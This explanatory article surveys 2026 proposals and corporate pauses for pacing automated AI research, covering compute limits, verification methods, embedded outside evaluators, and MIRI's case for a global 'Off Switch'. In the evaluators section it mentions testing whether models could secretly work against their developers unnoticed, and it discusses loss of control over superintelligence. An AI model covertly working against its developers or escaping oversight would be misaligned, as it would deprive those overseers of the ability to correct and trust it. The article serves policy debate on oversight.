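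The group admits that 1% a month is enormously high, and compares it with the American aviation rule of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk cap would let a company earn permission to go faster by using safer designs or better monitoring. But nobody has a tested way to estimate such a risk, companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked. A compute share is cruder but much harder to abuse in this way, because it is the same for everybody.

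### Moving resources to safer work

The Institute for Progress wants to redirect research more than restrain it. Fist and colleagues propose that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crosses a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to either spreading and applying existing AI or making further automation safer.

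Under this design AI could still improve much faster than it does today, since the pace Fist and colleagues want to avoid is a jump the size of Claude Mythos every day. They also think thresholds could bring the two sides of the debate together, because people who expect no dangerous acceleration lose nothing by agreeing to act if one occurs. One possible incentive is a government contract that subsidises compute for a company's alignment team.

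Incentives are easier to legislate than bans, but a company can turn them down, and is most likely to when the research it would give up is most valuable. Incentives also work only if the research they encourage is different in kind from the research it replaces. Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that research on alignment, and on how models work internally, can improve capabilities too.

### Halting when a condition is met

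Conditional halts vary greatly in scope. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes audits that stop a single piece of work until the people responsible can explain it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of any model that reaches certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The broadest halt would stop frontier development worldwide.

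A complete halt is simple to check inside a company, where any large training run is a violation. It is much harder between countries that distrust each other. Fist and colleagues list some methods that might help:

- chips that securely report what code they are running;
- spot checks on samples of a data centre's calculations;
- AI systems trusted by both sides that inspect secret records and report only whether there was a violation;
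- power meters that show what type of work a data centre is doing.

None of these is mature. Fist and colleagues warn that without them, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because governments can enforce only what they can verify. The AI Futures Project similarly expects that an international agreement made without preparation might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips.

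### What the companies paused in 2026

No law required any of the 2026 pauses. OpenAI's followed the attack on Hugging Face and later incidents with its agents.

| Company | When | What it paused | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February to June | Release of Claude Mythos | Released in June |
| OpenAI | Two weeks in August | Reinforcement learning for models headed for release | Restarted its largest planned run on 28 August |
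| Anthropic | Several weeks in summer | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | After several weeks |
| OpenAI | From late September | Other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models | When it had additional safeguards |
| Anthropic | November to January | Main training of its next model | January at the earliest |
| Anthropic | From November | General release of new frontier models | When it can better detect misuse |

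By late November, OpenAI had released new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, so it had presumably resumed at least some of the work it stopped in September.

Anthropic's delay is also narrower than the headlines suggested. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. But Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and compliance, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Fist and colleagues want governments to encourage moves like these.

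If Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times the old one for the twelve months to October 2026, the acceleration that METR measured put the company almost eleven months ahead of its old trend. Stopping everything for six weeks at that pace would give up about two and a half months of old-pace progress, or a quarter of the gain. The real loss is smaller because not everything stopped. The company also returns to its previous speed when a pause ends, so pacing in the full sense would need a limit that stays in place.

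Outsiders can't verify much of this either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk, so even this critic believes something was delayed. He finds it telling that the products that sell now, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, arrived on schedule.

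Competitors didn't stop, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Nearly every mechanism described above relies on someone independent being able to see what a company is doing. The first step proposed in Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was therefore to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The next two were to coordinate the pace of development across the industry and to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

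On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo, for example, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

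OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is a useful safeguard, but readers may still not learn what the employees said.

There has already been friction over such conversations. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, as reported in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. The company disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Evaluators can't do their work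 if employees avoid them.

A company can also withdraw voluntary access just as an audit starts to constrain it. Readers of the AI Futures Project article made this point and suggested modeling auditors on bank examiners, who have a legal right of access.

In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei wants federal law to require embedded evaluators, testing, the speed limit on self-improvement, and risk assessments before each training run and before internal use. Under his proposal, states could go further, and companies that complied could still be sued. thezvi supports most of this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubts that it would bind a company that wanted to evade it. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework for California's law and keeps another as its own policy.

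Hours after that essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Such a cap on capability would require a way to measure intelligence well above human level.

### The letter, the accord and the dialogue

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It doesn't ask for a pause. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

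The signatories agree on less than their number might imply. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather have the companies design the mechanisms before the government steps in. Fist and colleagues found some empirical support for the letter's first claim, that companies are close to automating AI research. The claims that this would be dangerous and that pacing is a good remedy rest more on qualitative arguments.

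The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary. It encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor, and it covers internal controls rather than the speed of AI development. It has had at least one visible result, since OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord. But OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger promise, so the accord's weaker common standard may have made it easier for OpenAI to retreat from that promise.

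The United States and China also agreed in September to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, with another exchange due by November. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits development. Fist and colleagues want American officials to use the talks to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare for verification. That work could begin long before the two countries agree on a limit.

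President Trump is the main obstacle in Washington. ChinaTalk reports that he called the whole thing a conspiracy in the week of Amodei's first essay. He later praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and showed little interest in hindering an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is another opponent. In Paris in June 2025, he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that the way to make AI safe is to develop it in the open. Nvidia has since led a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Openness does let more people find faults, but no regulator can impose a nine-month delay on a model that has already been published. A slowdown might also reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

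### Whether progress is outrunning oversight

The argument for pacing has four premises:

1. Oversight takes a minimum amount of time.
2. AI progress is outrunning it.
3. Companies and countries can coordinate a slowdown.
4. They would use the extra time well enough to justify the cost.

There is good evidence that oversight takes time today. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic, and Apollo's first assessment will take longer than the longest wait Amodei proposes. AI might shorten this work by reading the records. But Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI systems as an unsolved problem and report that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

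The second premise is more controversial. Ball accepts that weak recursion could speed up AI progress but denies that this justifies banning the use of AI in AI research. Developers have used AI to improve AI for years, and the same abilities that create risks also produce medicines and materials. Hostile states may already know about the software flaws that AI finds. Every leading company also relies on AI to monitor its agents and strengthen its security, so a ban could make AI less safe.

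This is a strong objection to banning all AI assistance, which the AI Futures Project mentions as an extreme option. It is weaker against a 90-day wait, during which researchers could keep using the previous quarter's models, and it barely applies to a compute limit. Ball himself supports embedded evaluators, audits and the disclosure of worrying incidents. In practice, then, the two sides disagree about whether to limit the speed of AI development in addition to the measures they both accept.

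### Whether rivals would slow down too

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers didn't slow down at all, a 90-day wait could use up that lead in two to four generations.

The AI Futures Project thinks this exaggerates the danger. It puts the raw lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. Slowing down might even lengthen the lead if American companies used the time to improve their security. If they race to superhuman AI before they can protect their models from theft, China could steal it almost immediately.

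This argument depends on how much Chinese progress comes from imitation, and on American companies using the extra time to improve security. Even if the argument is right, the group thinks a purely domestic slowdown would gain at most about a year. An international slowdown could gain years, potentially decades, which is why verification matters so much.

US law may be a bigger obstacle to slowing AI development than China. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require a slowdown almost immediately. A reader who knows the procedure in detail replied that no statute mentions limits on AI training. The Defense Production Act, the most likely candidate, exists to make factories produce more. He estimated that a new law followed by ordinary rule-making would take four to six years. Coding could be fully automated by then, since the group's median dates for that ranged from 2027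 to 2030. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

In a crisis, legislators can pass a law within a week, but they can't train auditors to check compute allocations that quickly. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends trying out the rules now at a low level, for example by reserving 5% to 20% of compute for safety.

### Whether the time is worth the cost

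Slowing AI also delays its benefits, including new medicines. If a cure came a year later, some people who would have lived to receive it would die first. Some forms of pacing reduce this harm, because a company that must use most of its compute to serve customers may spread today's AI faster.

The disagreement over delay is about how likely a catastrophe is and how much a delay would reduce that chance. Suppose a year's delay means losing one year of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe would mean losing a hundred such years. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks the chance is already below 1% should reject a delay on roughly these terms. If they put it at 40%, a small reduction would justify the delay, but they would still have to believe that a year of extra work would achieve it.

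Compute accumulated during a pause could undo part of the pause's benefit. Suppose companies stop training larger models for two years while their compute triples each year. When the pause ends, they can immediately train a model with nine times the compute. The relationship that Cunningham and colleagues found in past models implies that this would add about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Society would get that improvement in one step. Using the chips to serve customers during the pause doesn't prevent this, since companies can switch them back to training. The remedy is to slow chip purchases as well, or to raise the limit on training gradually.

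Pacing also gives power to whoever sets the limit. Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep others out. The danger is greatest where officials have the most discretion, as with a cap on estimated risk. A government worried about this could begin with limits that apply equally to every large developer, publish whether each company complies, and let independent assessors decide on exceptions. Such limits would be less precise, and companies with good safety records would reasonably complain about being treated like everyone else.

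### The case for a capacity to halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, considers all this inadequate. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that developers have no robust way to control superintelligent AI. They say that losing control is the default outcome and would probably cause human extinction. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI development anywhere. They expect this to lead to a worldwide halt, possibly lasting decades, until researchers are justifiably confident that they can continue safely.

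They compare this with three alternatives and find each too dangerous:

- A US government project to build superintelligence first would start an arms race, and could still lose control of the result.
- Light regulation of private companies would leave them racing one another, and would let dangerous models spread.
- Mutual threats of sabotage might slow everyone down, but only while countries can see into each other's projects, and they could escalate into war.

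Barnett and Scher concede that a halt is hard to carry out, delays AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. They also rate its risk of locking in bad values or a bad regime as moderate, no lower than the risk under light regulation.

The case for the halt depends heavily on their view of alignment. If researchers don't know how to control superintelligence, they still won't know after a 90-day wait between generations, though a series of short delays could be enough if they are steadily learning. The case for the Off Switch depends less on that dispute, since a government can want the ability to stop without planning to use it, as with other emergency powers. But an institution able to shut down AI research everywhere would concentrate an extraordinary amount of power, and its design would need at least as much attention as the chips.

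In his second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. thezvi finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover this, and asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined.
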